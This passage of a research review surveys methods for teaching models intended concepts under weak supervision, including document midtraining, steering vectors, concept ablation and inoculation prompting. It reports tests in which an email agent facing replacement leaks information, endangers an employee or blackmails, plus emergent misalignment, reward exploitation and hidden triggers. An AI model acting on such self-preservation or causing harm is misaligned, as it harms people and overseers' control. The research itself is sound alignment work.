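| Mistral-Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

Seven of the twelve intervals lie above zero, one of them barely, and none lies below. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. Only Granite and Gemma showed an interaction for both values, and the Llama model showed none for affordability.

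A positive interaction can mean that the documents made a decline smaller, not that the cheese conversations strengthened the value. OLMo was more pro-American after the documents alone than after both stages. For its interaction to be positive, the cheese data must have lowered its pro-American score both with and without the documents, but by less with them.

Each condition in the reproduction had only one training run, so some of the variation between models may be chance. The original result still shows that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous data, but it seems developers can't count on this effect in any given small model.

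A developer who only wants the model to have the right values may not care which stage produced them. The difference matters more for weak labels, because if the documents install a value regardless of later training, we learn little from the experiment about how a model interprets labels, and the salience explanation loses its main support.

### An email agent that faces replacement

Li and colleagues then applied the method to a real problem for AI developers. In tests of *agentic misalignment*, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from its messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model does harm.

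The specification for this test is about self-preservation and the protection of goals. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the reasoning that the end justifies the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own ending.

The demonstrations were conversations in which a user sent one message and the assistant replied in line with the specification. They involved no tools, no long chain of emails and no threat that the model had to discover. In one version, the assistant wrote out its reasoning before replying. Li and colleagues based this version on *deliberative alignment*, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about a specification. The main baseline is fine-tuning on this version without the documents.

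Baines and colleagues later ran the same test on the released models. Each cell in the table gives the published misalignment rate in per cent, followed by their measurement.

| Model | Before either stage | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 / 67.4 | 48 / 47.9 | 5 / 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 / 50.9 | 14 / 14.0 | 7 / 10.7 |

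For Qwen2.5, demonstrations alone removed less than a third of the misalignment, and adding the documents removed nearly all of it. For Qwen3, demonstrations alone removed most of the misalignment, and the published advantage of seven percentage points shrank to about three when Baines and colleagues measured it.

Li and colleagues report that neither stage alone came close to the combination. This is true of the documents on both models and of the demonstrations on Qwen2.5. It overstates the gap on Qwen3, where demonstrations with reasoning lowered the rate from 54% to 14% without the documents.

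The documents also partly replaced the written reasoning. On both models, training on documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning worked better than training only on demonstrations with reasoning. Li and colleagues see this as a practical advantage because developers often read a model's reasoning to check what it is doing, and training the model on approved reasoning may make that check less informative.

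Baines and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning stage. Their Qwen2.5 models had misalignment rates of 6% with the documents and 44% without, close to the original results. But they reused the weight changes that Li and colleagues had obtained by training on the documents, so this confirms only the second stage of training.

#### How many demonstrations the documents save

Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models first trained on the documents did better at every size. On Qwen2.5, they matched the other models with about 40 times less fine-tuning data, so a developer would need 2,000 demonstrations instead of 80,000. On Qwen3, they needed about 60 times less data for demonstrations without reasoning and 10 times less for those with it.

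Measured by how few examples a model needs, this is a very large increase in salience. The saving is only in demonstrations, since every model with the advantage had also been trained on 41 million tokens of documents. That may still be worthwhile, because a language model can easily write documents, while good demonstrations may need careful checking. The exact ratios are less certain than the main result, because they come from one training run per condition.

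The documents' advantage can disappear with enough demonstrations. On Qwen3, fine-tuning with reasoning eventually brought misalignment close to zero with or without the documents, so the test could no longer detect a difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may add little to heavy training in reasoning. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with unlabelled text.

### Narrow demonstrations and mistaken ones

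When demonstrations are correct, it does no harm if the documents eventually lose their effect, because the demonstrations also teach the intended behaviour. But if a weak supervisor had supplied the demonstrations, long training would move the model towards the supervisor's mistakes.

No supervisor made mistakes in these experiments. The cheese preferences were ambiguous because they fitted two values equally well. The conversations for the email agent were narrow because they covered much simpler situations than the test. In both cases, a model could follow the specification perfectly and agree with every demonstration. This corresponds to the ambiguous version of the two-feature example, in which the more salient feature keeps its lead.

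Erroneous labels would conflict with the documents. If the documents say that the model should approve only correct solutions, but the supervisor approves 20% of the incorrect ones, the model might learn to describe its task as the documents do and still approve whatever the supervisor would. Baines and colleagues found that even a small share of contrary demonstrations could override the documents in an invented shipping task.

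The results are still indirectly relevant to a mistaken supervisor. Documents that reduce the number of labels a model needs would let developers stop training early, as prompts might. Developers could also use the documents to explain that the supervisor is fallible and what it tends to get wrong, though none of these experiments tried this. The explanation might help the model discount the supervisor's mistakes, but it might also backfire, because describing those mistakes would make the competing concept more salient too.

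None of them measured PGR either. A direct test could copy the design of the cheese experiment. Two students would train on the same weak labels, but first, one would read documents explaining that the labels are attempts to identify true statements, and the other would read equally long documents explaining that the labels record the supervisor's opinions. The ceiling models would read the same documents before training on correct labels. If the first student recovered more of the gap, the stated concept would have caused the improvement, even though some labels contradicted it.

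### Rules with and without reasons

A specification can list rules alone or also give the reasons behind them. Li and colleagues compared the two using three specifications built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the values and motivations behind each rule. The third gave no reasons but expanded each rule into many subrules, making it as long as the second. The Qwen models received the same amount of document and fine-tuning data for each specification.

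Adding either subrules or reasons to the rules reduced agentic misalignment. Reasons were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. With the rules alone, this appeared in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Subrules reduced these rates to 12% and 2%, and reasons reduced them to 2% and 0%.

The matched lengths and data make this a fairly clean comparison, so reasons did not work merely by giving the model more to read, at least for this failure. But subrules also helped, so the results don't support a simple contrast between understanding and obedience. Subrules and good reasons both exclude some wrong interpretations of a short rule, but a reason may also exclude interpretations that nobody thought to write a subrule for.

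Kutasov and colleagues found a similar benefit from putting reasons into the demonstrations themselves. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could have pursued its goal unethically but didn't. Although these scenarios closely resembled the test, misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses using extra instructions about ethics and transparency, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every transcript, but it was more likely to discuss its values. Training on these responses reduced misalignment to about 3%.

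The new responses may have been better in other ways, so the added reasons may not explain all of the improvement. But a separate dataset suggests that the quality of the explanation matters a great deal. It contained only three million tokens of conversations in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and training on it reduced misalignment to about 1%. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

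### Trials on Gemini and Claude

Li and colleagues experimented on models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. In June 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported trying the method on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. They started with a short list of desirable traits. For midtraining, they generated Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers set in a world where Gemini has those traits. For fine-tuning, they put the relevant trait in the instructions to the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, had it write answers, and removed the instructions before training.

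They tested the models in four situations unlike the training conversations. In one, the model acted as a therapist for a client with delusions. In another, it could break a constraint to meet a performance target. The others were the agentic misalignment test and a five-turn conversation in which an auditor tried to provoke a violation of a given trait. Fine-tuning on the chats improved behaviour in all four. Midtraining helped in most of them and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning. General capabilities stayed roughly the same.

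This is encouraging, but the team spent many weeks without a positive result from midtraining, and its early models often lost much of their general ability. The team speculates that it helped to start from a pretrained model without chat training, because that model had not yet learned chat skills that the documents could erase.

The early models could also name the traits before they reliably showed them. When researchers asked for important principles that a language model should follow, the midtrained models listed more of the intended ones, but often didn't follow them in conversation. Tests of knowledge are therefore a poor measure of salience in this setting, because a model can state a concept without using it, just as a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

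Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between recall and behaviour. Among Claude models trained on different collections of constitution documents, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. The two findings are compatible, since larger and better collections could improve both recall and behaviour without one causing the other.

A training set can mislead a model even when each example in it is reasonable. The Google DeepMind team tried to fine-tune Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Every example made sense, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" The team suspects that documents built from a short list of traits cause a similar problem. If every document describes a situation that calls for a trait, the model can predict the text equally well by assuming that the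 trait always applies. The best set of documents came from a fuller specification that also covered how to balance the traits and when not to follow them.

Kutasov and colleagues used documents for a different reason. They suspected that Claude misbehaved in unfamiliar situations because its safety training didn't cover them, so it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AI systems, including those in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then on generic chat data. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

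The improvement also lasted through further reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that later training won't erase what the model learned from the documents. But this training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the constitution also calls for, so it didn't push the model away from what it had learned.

### Documents during pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents at an earlier stage, during pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. For one model, about 1% of the training text was artificial documents about AIs that behave well when the stakes are high. They tested the models on questions each offering two actions, one aligned with the developers' intentions and one not.

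The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. Direct preparation partly explains the 9%, because the researchers had generated an average of 2,815 aligned documents for each of those questions. On questions for which they had generated none, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, which rules out the simplest form of leakage. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, so the model may have learned to recognise options that sound aligned without becoming more likely to choose them in a real task.

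All the models then received the same further training in following instructions and human preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the documents. Training on the documents lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points.

Developers can wait until the end of pretraining to introduce the documents. After the same subsequent training, models trained on the documents throughout pretraining had a misalignment rate of 13.2%, while models trained on a tenth as many, in a short stage at the end, had a rate of 15.2%. Developers could therefore train an existing model on such documents without the expense of pretraining a new one.

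Tice and colleagues also trained a model on documents about AIs that behave badly. Before further training, it chose the misaligned action slightly more often than the ordinary model on the questions those documents covered (51% against 45%). After further training, it chose that action less often than the ordinary model did. This may be because reading about misaligned behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which later training can then suppress. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same collection of documents and got largely negative results, with good and bad examples often having much the same effect. It offers a similar explanation. If that is right, documents may make the distinction between good and bad behaviour more salient, while the later labels teach the model which to choose.

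## The case for steering during training

Prompts and documents make a concept more salient through text. Developers can also change the model's internal activations while it trains on the labels. They can strengthen the intended concept or disable a competing one, if they can locate it. This approach doesn't rely on the model to infer the right concept from what it reads.

### Finding a direction and using it

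At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. We can treat that list, *h*, as a point in a space with as many dimensions. A *concept direction* is a vector in this space along which a concept varies. The usual way to find one is to record the model's activations on text that shows the concept and on text that doesn't, then subtract the averages:

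v = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

*Steering* adds a multiple of this vector to the activations, so that *h* becomes h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α steers away from the concept. Developers can also *project out* the direction, which removes whatever part of *h* lies along it:

h becomes h − [(h·v)/(v·v)] v

Suppose activations have only two coordinates and average (5, 3) on true statements and (2, −1) on false ones. Then *v* is the difference, (3, 4). With α = 0.5, steering moves an activation of (1, 2) to (2.5, 4). Projecting *v* out of (1, 2) instead gives (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along *v*.

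Steering moves the two averages to (6.5, 5) and (3.5, 1), so they stay as far apart as before. Projecting moves both to (1.76, −1.32), so they coincide. Adding a fixed vector gives every input the same amount more of the concept, so it doesn't make true statements easier to tell from false ones, at least for a linear layer that reads the steered activations. This suits a trait that the model should show in all its answers, such as honesty. To widen the gap between true and false statements, developers would have to scale up the component along *v*, as in the two-feature example.

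*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) found directions for character traits. A language model answers questions that invite a trait, such as being "evil", first with instructions to show the trait and then with instructions to avoid it. Another model discards answers that don't follow the instructions. The developers run the model they want to steer on both sets of answers, average its activations over the response tokens at each layer, and take the difference between the two averages.

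The two sets of answers differ in content, so the resulting vector may include more than the trait. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids this by having the model read the same answer under two system prompts. One describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, so only the description of the speaker differs.

Nadaf studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Adding the reckless directions to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, without any fine-tuning, raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as the strength increased. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The directions therefore influence behaviour, which a linear probe alone can't establish.

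### Three tactics in the two-feature example

During training, developers could add the direction for the intended concept, remove the direction for a competing one, or add the direction for an unwanted one and stop adding it afterwards. Adding the unwanted concept leaves training with less error to correct by building that concept into the weights, because the added direction already supplies it.

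The two-feature example shows how differently these tactics can turn out. In that example, the weak labels fit the competing feature *e* better than the intended feature *z*, and a fully trained student follows *e*. Suppose an intervention makes the model add a fixed multiple of *z* or *e* to its prediction during training. The table uses 0.6*z* and 0.8*e*, the best predictions of the label from each feature alone. In every row, the student trains until its error stops falling, and the developers then remove the intervention.

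| Intervention during training | Student's prediction afterwards | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27z + 0.67e | 75% | −0.25 |
| Add 0.6z | −0.33z + 0.67e | 75% | −0.25 |
| Remove e | 0.60z | 100% | 1 |
| Add 0.8e | 0.27z − 0.13e | 100% | 1 |

Adding the intended feature makes the student learn a negative weight on it. Stopping early no longer helps, because once 0.6*z* is added, the remaining error is uncorrelated with *z* and the first step of training adds weight only to *e*.

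The student follows *z* if the developers remove the competitor, *e*, or if they add between 0.4*e* and about 0.93*e*. If they add less, the student still follows *e*, and if they add more, it learns to predict the opposite of *e* and its accuracy falls to 25%.

The results change if *e* fits the labels perfectly, as the supervisor's own opinion does. Adding the whole of *e* then leaves no error, so the student learns nothing. Removing exactly *e* would still work, but developers may not be able to isolate it. If they subtract the average activation on examples labelled "no" from the average on those labelled "yes", the resulting vector includes some of *z*, because the supervisor approves true statements more often than false ones. Projecting out that vector makes the two averages equal, and a linear output layer can then do no better than a constant guess.

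### Why adding the intended concept can prevent its being learned

Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce whatever error remains. If an added vector already makes the model produce the labelled answers, little error remains, so fine-tuning changes the weights little.

Suppose fitting the training answers requires an activation of 4 along some concept direction, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training raises the activation to 4. If the developers add a steering vector that contributes 2 throughout training, the model only has to reach 2 by itself, and it stays at 2 when they remove the vector. If the vector contributes 5, the model's own activation has to fall to −1, so the model ends with less of the concept than it had at the start.

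Grant and colleagues observed a similar effect when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on "evil" answers while adding the evil vector, then removed the vector. The model's activations were 7.0 units lower along the evil direction than the original model's, whereas ordinary training on the same answers had raised them by 5.7 units. In another test, they took a model they had already trained to give evil answers and trained it further on such answers. Its evil score was 61 points lower out of 100 when they added the vector during this further training than when they didn't.

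That is a good result when the trait is evil. But if the vector had represented honesty and the training answers had been honest, the same process might have made the model less honest. So the evidence that steering can prevent a bad trait is also evidence against adding the intended direction during training and removing it afterward.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested the opposite intervention. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while subtracting a direction associated with broad misalignment. Averaged over three training runs, 49.7% of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 24.2% without steering. Steering with random vectors of the same size gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%. They suggest that training overcompensated for the subtraction.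 In the example above, subtracting 2 would make the model reach 6 by itself.

They also tried steering *toward* the misaligned direction during fine-tuning on insecure code. Misalignment rose no higher than it did with a random vector. This is the closest available test of adding a concept to make a model learn it, but it was a single run on a model that barely becomes misaligned from insecure code anyway.

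Taken literally, these results suggest that developers should steer *away* from the concept they want the model to learn. This works in the two-feature example, where subtracting 0.6*z* throughout training produces a student that predicts 0.87*z* + 0.67*e* and so follows *z* everywhere. However, the bad medical advice consistently displayed the trait that Drake and Eberstadt subtracted, whereas weak labels only partly support the intended concept, and a large network might compensate for the subtraction with a competing concept.

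#### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the vector in place at test time. The model then keeps the support it had during training, but developers have to apply the vector whenever they use the model. Keeping the vector doesn't protect the concept from contrary labels. In the two-feature example, a student that keeps the added 0.6*z* is right everywhere early in training, but full training brings its total prediction back to 0.27*z* + 0.67*e*, the same as without steering.

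Alternatively, developers could train the vector's effect into the weights before using any weak labels. They would collect answers from the steered model, fine-tune the unsteered model on them, and then start weak-label training without a vector, so the vector could no longer replace what the weights should learn. Steering would then be a way to prepare the model, like training on documents, and its effect would have to last through training on the supervisor's mistakes.

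The steered model could also relabel the training examples, and the student would then learn from the new labels without steering. Somerstep and colleagues similarly had a strong model rewrite weak answers before training on them. The supervisor's labels might still help developers choose the direction and strength of the steering. Relabeling avoids training on the supervisor's mistakes, but the student would copy the steered model's mistakes instead.

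A search of arXiv preprints found no direct test of steering a strong student while it trains on a weak supervisor's labels. Most experiments on steering during training use data that consistently displays an unwanted trait. They show what happens to a concept when developers add or remove it, but they don't measure PGR or test whether the student corrects its supervisor.

### Removing a competing concept

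*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, projects out unwanted directions during fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how its activations change. They then look for the main directions of change with either principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features.

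Next, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate each direction most strongly and judges whether the direction represents the unwanted concept. The developers then return to the original model and fine-tune it again while projecting out the directions they selected. Because the projection applies in both the forward and the backward pass, the model has to learn the task without those directions. After training, the developers stop projecting.

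Drake and Eberstadt report the main results on emergent misalignment from insecure code. With directions from principal component analysis, the method reduced misalignment roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The method also suits weak labels, because developers don't need to name the competing concept before they begin. They can train once, see what the model learned, and then decide what to remove.

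Judging the directions may be harder with weak labels. Passages full of malice are easy to recognise, but the direction for "what the supervisor would say" might look much like the direction for truth, because most of the passages that activate it would be true.

Riché and colleagues compared an adapted version of concept ablation with other methods on nine tasks. Each task combined a trait the model should learn, such as answering in French, with one it should not, such as giving harmful advice. They took five candidate directions at each of three layers. For each direction, a language model read the 20 passages that activated it most, described the pattern, and rated its relevance to the unwanted trait from 0 to 100. They removed the directions that scored at least 70.

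In Riché and colleagues' experiments, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two traits, on average, than preventative steering or inoculation prompting, both of which supply the unwanted trait during training. But they found their directions with an auxiliary model trained only on the unwanted trait, not with a model fine-tuned on the task as in the original method. They were also testing a competing method of their own, and their averages had large uncertainty.

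#### When removal takes the task with it

In Nadaf's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of a model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf projected out the reckless directions throughout fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers to any of 83 groups of test questions. As a control, Nadaf projected out the same number of random directions, and the misalignment rate was 27.5%.

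When Nadaf fine-tuned the model as usual and projected out the directions only while it generated answers, misalignment fell by 36%. The directions were necessary for the trait to form, but once it had formed, the model could apparently express much of it without them. This supports intervening during training instead of correcting the student afterwards.

However, the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Its score for giving bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf warns that this drop isn't an independent finding, because the score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result. Giving reckless advice on one subject is also plausibly part of the trait that the projection removed. The intended and competing concepts may overlap even more in weak-label training, where the supervisor's opinion usually matches the truth.

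One response is to break the link between the concept and the labels without deleting the concept. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes finding a direction from the change in the model's weights, without labels for the concept. The method then acts on the weight updates, so the model can still represent the concept and use any helpful information it carries. This would help when the competing concept is partly right.

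But interventions on weight updates can fail where interventions on activations succeed. When Nadaf projected the reckless directions out of the weight updates, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection. The model could evidently learn the same trait through other changes to its weights. This result shows that blocking one direction of change may not be enough, though it doesn't refute the proposal, because the two methods find and use their directions differently.

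Projecting out a direction sets the component along it to zero at the chosen layer, so no change to earlier layers can bring it back there. Steering away from the direction subtracts a fixed amount from the component, and training can reverse that shift. This may explain why projection eliminated misalignment in Nadaf's experiment while subtraction doubled it in Drake and Eberstadt's.

### Supplying the unwanted concept during training

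*Preventative steering*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors*, adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Developers then remove the vector before they use the model. *Inoculation prompting* does something similar with words. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) give each training example an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and leave the instruction out at test time.

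Their simplest experiment used school maths questions with answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 learned both habits and applied them to other questions. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but almost never answered new questions in Spanish. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it learned Spanish and almost never used capitals.

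In a second dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues included an instruction to speak Spanish in the Spanish examples only, the model learned to answer in French. This design is closer to weak labels, where some examples support the intended concept and others contradict it, but it required knowing which examples were in Spanish.

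Tan and colleagues also tried to prevent emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code, on answers that exploited flaws in how a task was scored, and on unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training prompt greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A control prompt that discussed writing code without mentioning any flaw did not help, so the meaning of the prompt mattered.

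Drake and Eberstadt found similar results on a Qwen model trained on insecure code. Inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 0.0%, and the share of coherent answers rose from 65% to 87%. Riché and colleagues cite a larger test by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who used inoculation in reinforcement learning on production tasks. Cheating on those tasks led to misalignment, which inoculation reduced by 75–90%.

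Inoculation also worked with associations that a model had just learned. Tan and colleagues first trained a Qwen model to speak Spanish when the prompt said "You are Bob" and to use capitals when it said "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than an instruction to use capitals. Developers might therefore be able to teach a model about a supervisor's habits and then use the supervisor's name as an inoculation prompt.

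For weak labels, the training prompt might say "Answer as this supervisor would, including its mistakes", and at test time developers would ask for the truth instead. But a yes-or-no label contains only one answer, so if the prompt lets the model predict it perfectly, training on that label can't also teach the model about truth. Spanish and capitals avoid this problem because they are separate properties of the same answer, so a model that needs no further training in Spanish still has to learn capitals.

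By the same mechanism, an ordinary task prompt that names the intended concept during training may also account for the labels, so developers who remove the prompt afterwards could lose some of its benefit.

### How steering and inoculation differ

Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation on the "evil" trait. To make the comparison fair, they wrote the evil answers in capitals and set the strength of each method so that the model learned a similar amount of capitalisation under both. The model used capitals 99.4% of the time without a defence, 50.8% with steering and 54.8% with inoculation. Its evil score on the same data was 91.9 out of 100 without a defence, 37.5 with steering and 31.5 with inoculation. Both methods therefore prevented much of the harmful trait, but also about half of a harmless one. Stronger settings prevented nearly all of the evil but also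 blocked the capitals.

The researchers then measured the cosine between the direction in which training pushed the model's activations and the evil vector. A positive value means that training moves the model toward evil. Before any fine-tuning, the average was 0.0122. Inoculation prompts reduced it to 0.0023, while the steering vector reversed it to −0.0214. At that steering strength, training moved the model away from evil even though every training answer was evil.

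Inoculation prompts and the steering vector also affected the loss on the training text differently. The loss was 3.70 without a defence. Inoculation prompts lowered it to 3.36, so they made evil answers easier to predict, as we would expect if they accounted for the trait. The steering vector raised the loss to 3.97. It lowered the loss only at half that strength or less, but stronger vectors were better at preventing evil.

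A simple relation connects the loss to the push on the activations. Because steering adds αv at every token, the total loss *L* changes with the strength of steering as follows:

dL/dα = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ) · v

Training pushes activations in the direction that reduces the loss, so the total push, summed over all the tokens, is toward the trait as long as a slightly larger α would lower the loss. At the strength where the loss is lowest, the push along *v* is zero, and beyond that point it is away from the trait. In the earlier example, fitting the answers requires an activation of 4 and the model starts at 1, so adding 3 would minimise the loss. Adding 5 overshoots by 2, and training corrects this by lowering the model's own activation.

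This explains why steering could remove evil that a model had already learned, while inoculation removed much less. In the test that began with a model trained on evil answers, steering lowered the score by 61 points, and inoculation with several alternating prompts lowered it by 0.7. A single fixed prompt worked better on a model with a milder form of the trait, but still removed far less than steering.

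Grant and colleagues tested whether the direction of the push matters by altering it during one pass of training, without adding a vector or prompt. Forcing it away from evil reduced the evil score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it toward evil raised the score to 97.7 even when the training answers were harmless, though this badly damaged the model's coherence. But deleting the push along the evil vector left the score at 89.6, so inoculation can't work by bringing that push to zero. Inoculation remained effective when they deleted the push, and steering lost only part of its effect.

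The size of the reversal also didn't predict which method would work best. On Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation reduced the evil score to 0.9, while steering left it at 55.8. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering clearly reversed the push toward making up facts, but the score for that trait fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to control truthfulness with a single vector.

An unrelated vector or prompt usually didn't help, but one for a related trait sometimes did. A strong evil vector reduced learned sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 94.1 to 59.2, while an equally strong sycophancy vector only reduced evil from 91.7 to 81.4. A vector can therefore affect concepts other than the intended one, and developers should check its effect on the intended concept before using it.

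### Traits that remain after training

Inoculation can leave the unwanted trait in the model but make it depend on the prompt. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it wrote *secure* code could still bring out the misalignment it had learned from insecure code. Riché and colleagues found that prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, or merely resembled it, could also bring out the unwanted trait. A student trained on weak labels might appear to answer truthfully but give the supervisor's opinion when a question mentions the supervisor.

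Inoculation also needs a prompt that can bring out the trait before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They point out that it is simpler than steering because it changes only the prompts, but they also found, as Riché and colleagues report, that it works best when the prompt strongly elicits the trait. Instructing a model to imitate its supervisor's mistakes would probably help little if the model can't yet predict them.

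Riché and colleagues therefore tried using an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of added weights, to supply the trait. They trained this adapter on the unwanted trait alone and froze it, then trained a second adapter on the real task with the first attached. They discarded the first adapter before using the model. On three tasks where prompts couldn't produce the unwanted trait, inoculation prompting was among the least effective methods. Preventative steering worked on two of the tasks, and the adapters worked on all three. The basic adapter also left far fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompts did, but it retained less of the desired trait.

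A weak-label version could train the first adapter on the supervisor's opinions and the second on the same labels. The first adapter might then predict the labels so well that the second learned nothing. Some examples would have to distinguish the supervisor's opinion from the truth.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied what a few such examples can do. Most answers in their data showed both a desired and an unwanted trait, while 5% were clean, showing only the desired one. They kept the inoculation prompt on the mixed answers but gave the clean answers varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. They also repeated the clean answers until these made up 25% of training.

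Across six combinations of models and traits, this method let less of the unwanted trait leak and retained more of the desired trait than ordinary inoculation did. It still did better when ordinary inoculation repeated the clean answers equally often, so the different prompts contributed to the improvement. On average, though, it let more of the unwanted trait leak than training entirely on clean answers did.

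The clean answers had to be reliable, because putting mixed answers among them substantially increased leaks. Giving the inoculation prompt to some clean answers did little harm. For weak labels, the closest equivalent to a clean answer would be an expert's correction on a question the supervisor got wrong. Developers could train on those corrections with a prompt that asks for the truth, and on all the unchecked labels with a prompt that asks for the supervisor's opinion.

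## Does a raised concept survive labels that contradict it?

A few reliable corrections may protect a student from its supervisor's mistakes, but developers won't always have any. Without them, developers would have to make the intended concept more prominent, train on the weak labels, and hope the concept survives the labels that contradict it. Most of the evidence for prompts and documents comes from training on labels that agree with the intended concept. When Baines and colleagues added a few contrary examples, their documents lost most of their effect.

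After training on labels that contradict the intended concept, a model may still follow the concept, or it may mostly copy the labels but follow the concept somewhat more often than it would have if the concept's salience had not been raised first. That smaller benefit would still raise PGR, so experiments need a control model trained without that step.

### Shortcuts that return with more labels

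The problem is older than training on documents. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) used prompts to ask RoBERTa whether one sentence implies another, or whether two questions mean the same thing. Models often answer yes when the two texts share their words, as the model did in the example of the lawyer and the judge. Each task has a challenge set that includes pairs on which this shortcut fails.

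They tested the model with the prompt alone, then fine-tuned it with the prompt in place on up to 512 labelled examples per class. Each cell in the table gives the score on the ordinary test, then on the challenge set. The scores are accuracy for the first two tasks and F1 for the third.

| Task | Prompt only | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication (MNLI) | 51.1 / 62.6 | 84.3 / 54.8 | 82.7 / 60.2 |
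| Implication (SNLI) | 49.7 / 64.7 | 88.1 / 50.1 | 87.6 / 55.4 |
| Same question (QQP) | 35.4 / 51.8 | 82.1 / 29.6 | 81.5 / 37.1 |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at the ordinary tests but worse on the challenge sets. On one group of MNLI challenge pairs, where the sentences share their words but the first doesn't imply the second, median accuracy fell below 10%.

The labels were correct, but few or none of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. In the two-feature example, the more salient feature stayed more salient when the labels were ambiguous. Here, the prompt may never have made the intended concept more salient than the shortcut, since the prompted model scored only about 50% on the ordinary implication tests. The labels could then strengthen whichever feature was easier to learn.

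A little of the prompt's benefit did last. Models fine-tuned with a new output layer and no prompt scored slightly lower than the prompted models on the challenge sets for MNLI (52.6), SNLI (49.8) and QQP (26.8).

The penalty in the last column discourages the model from moving away from its pretrained weights:

loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ(θ − θ\*)²

Here θ\* is a weight's pretrained value, θ is its current value, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α balances the two terms. The penalty recovered 34% to 69% of the loss on the challenge sets and lowered scores on the ordinary tests by at most 1.6 points. Freezing some of the model's layers gave mixed results.

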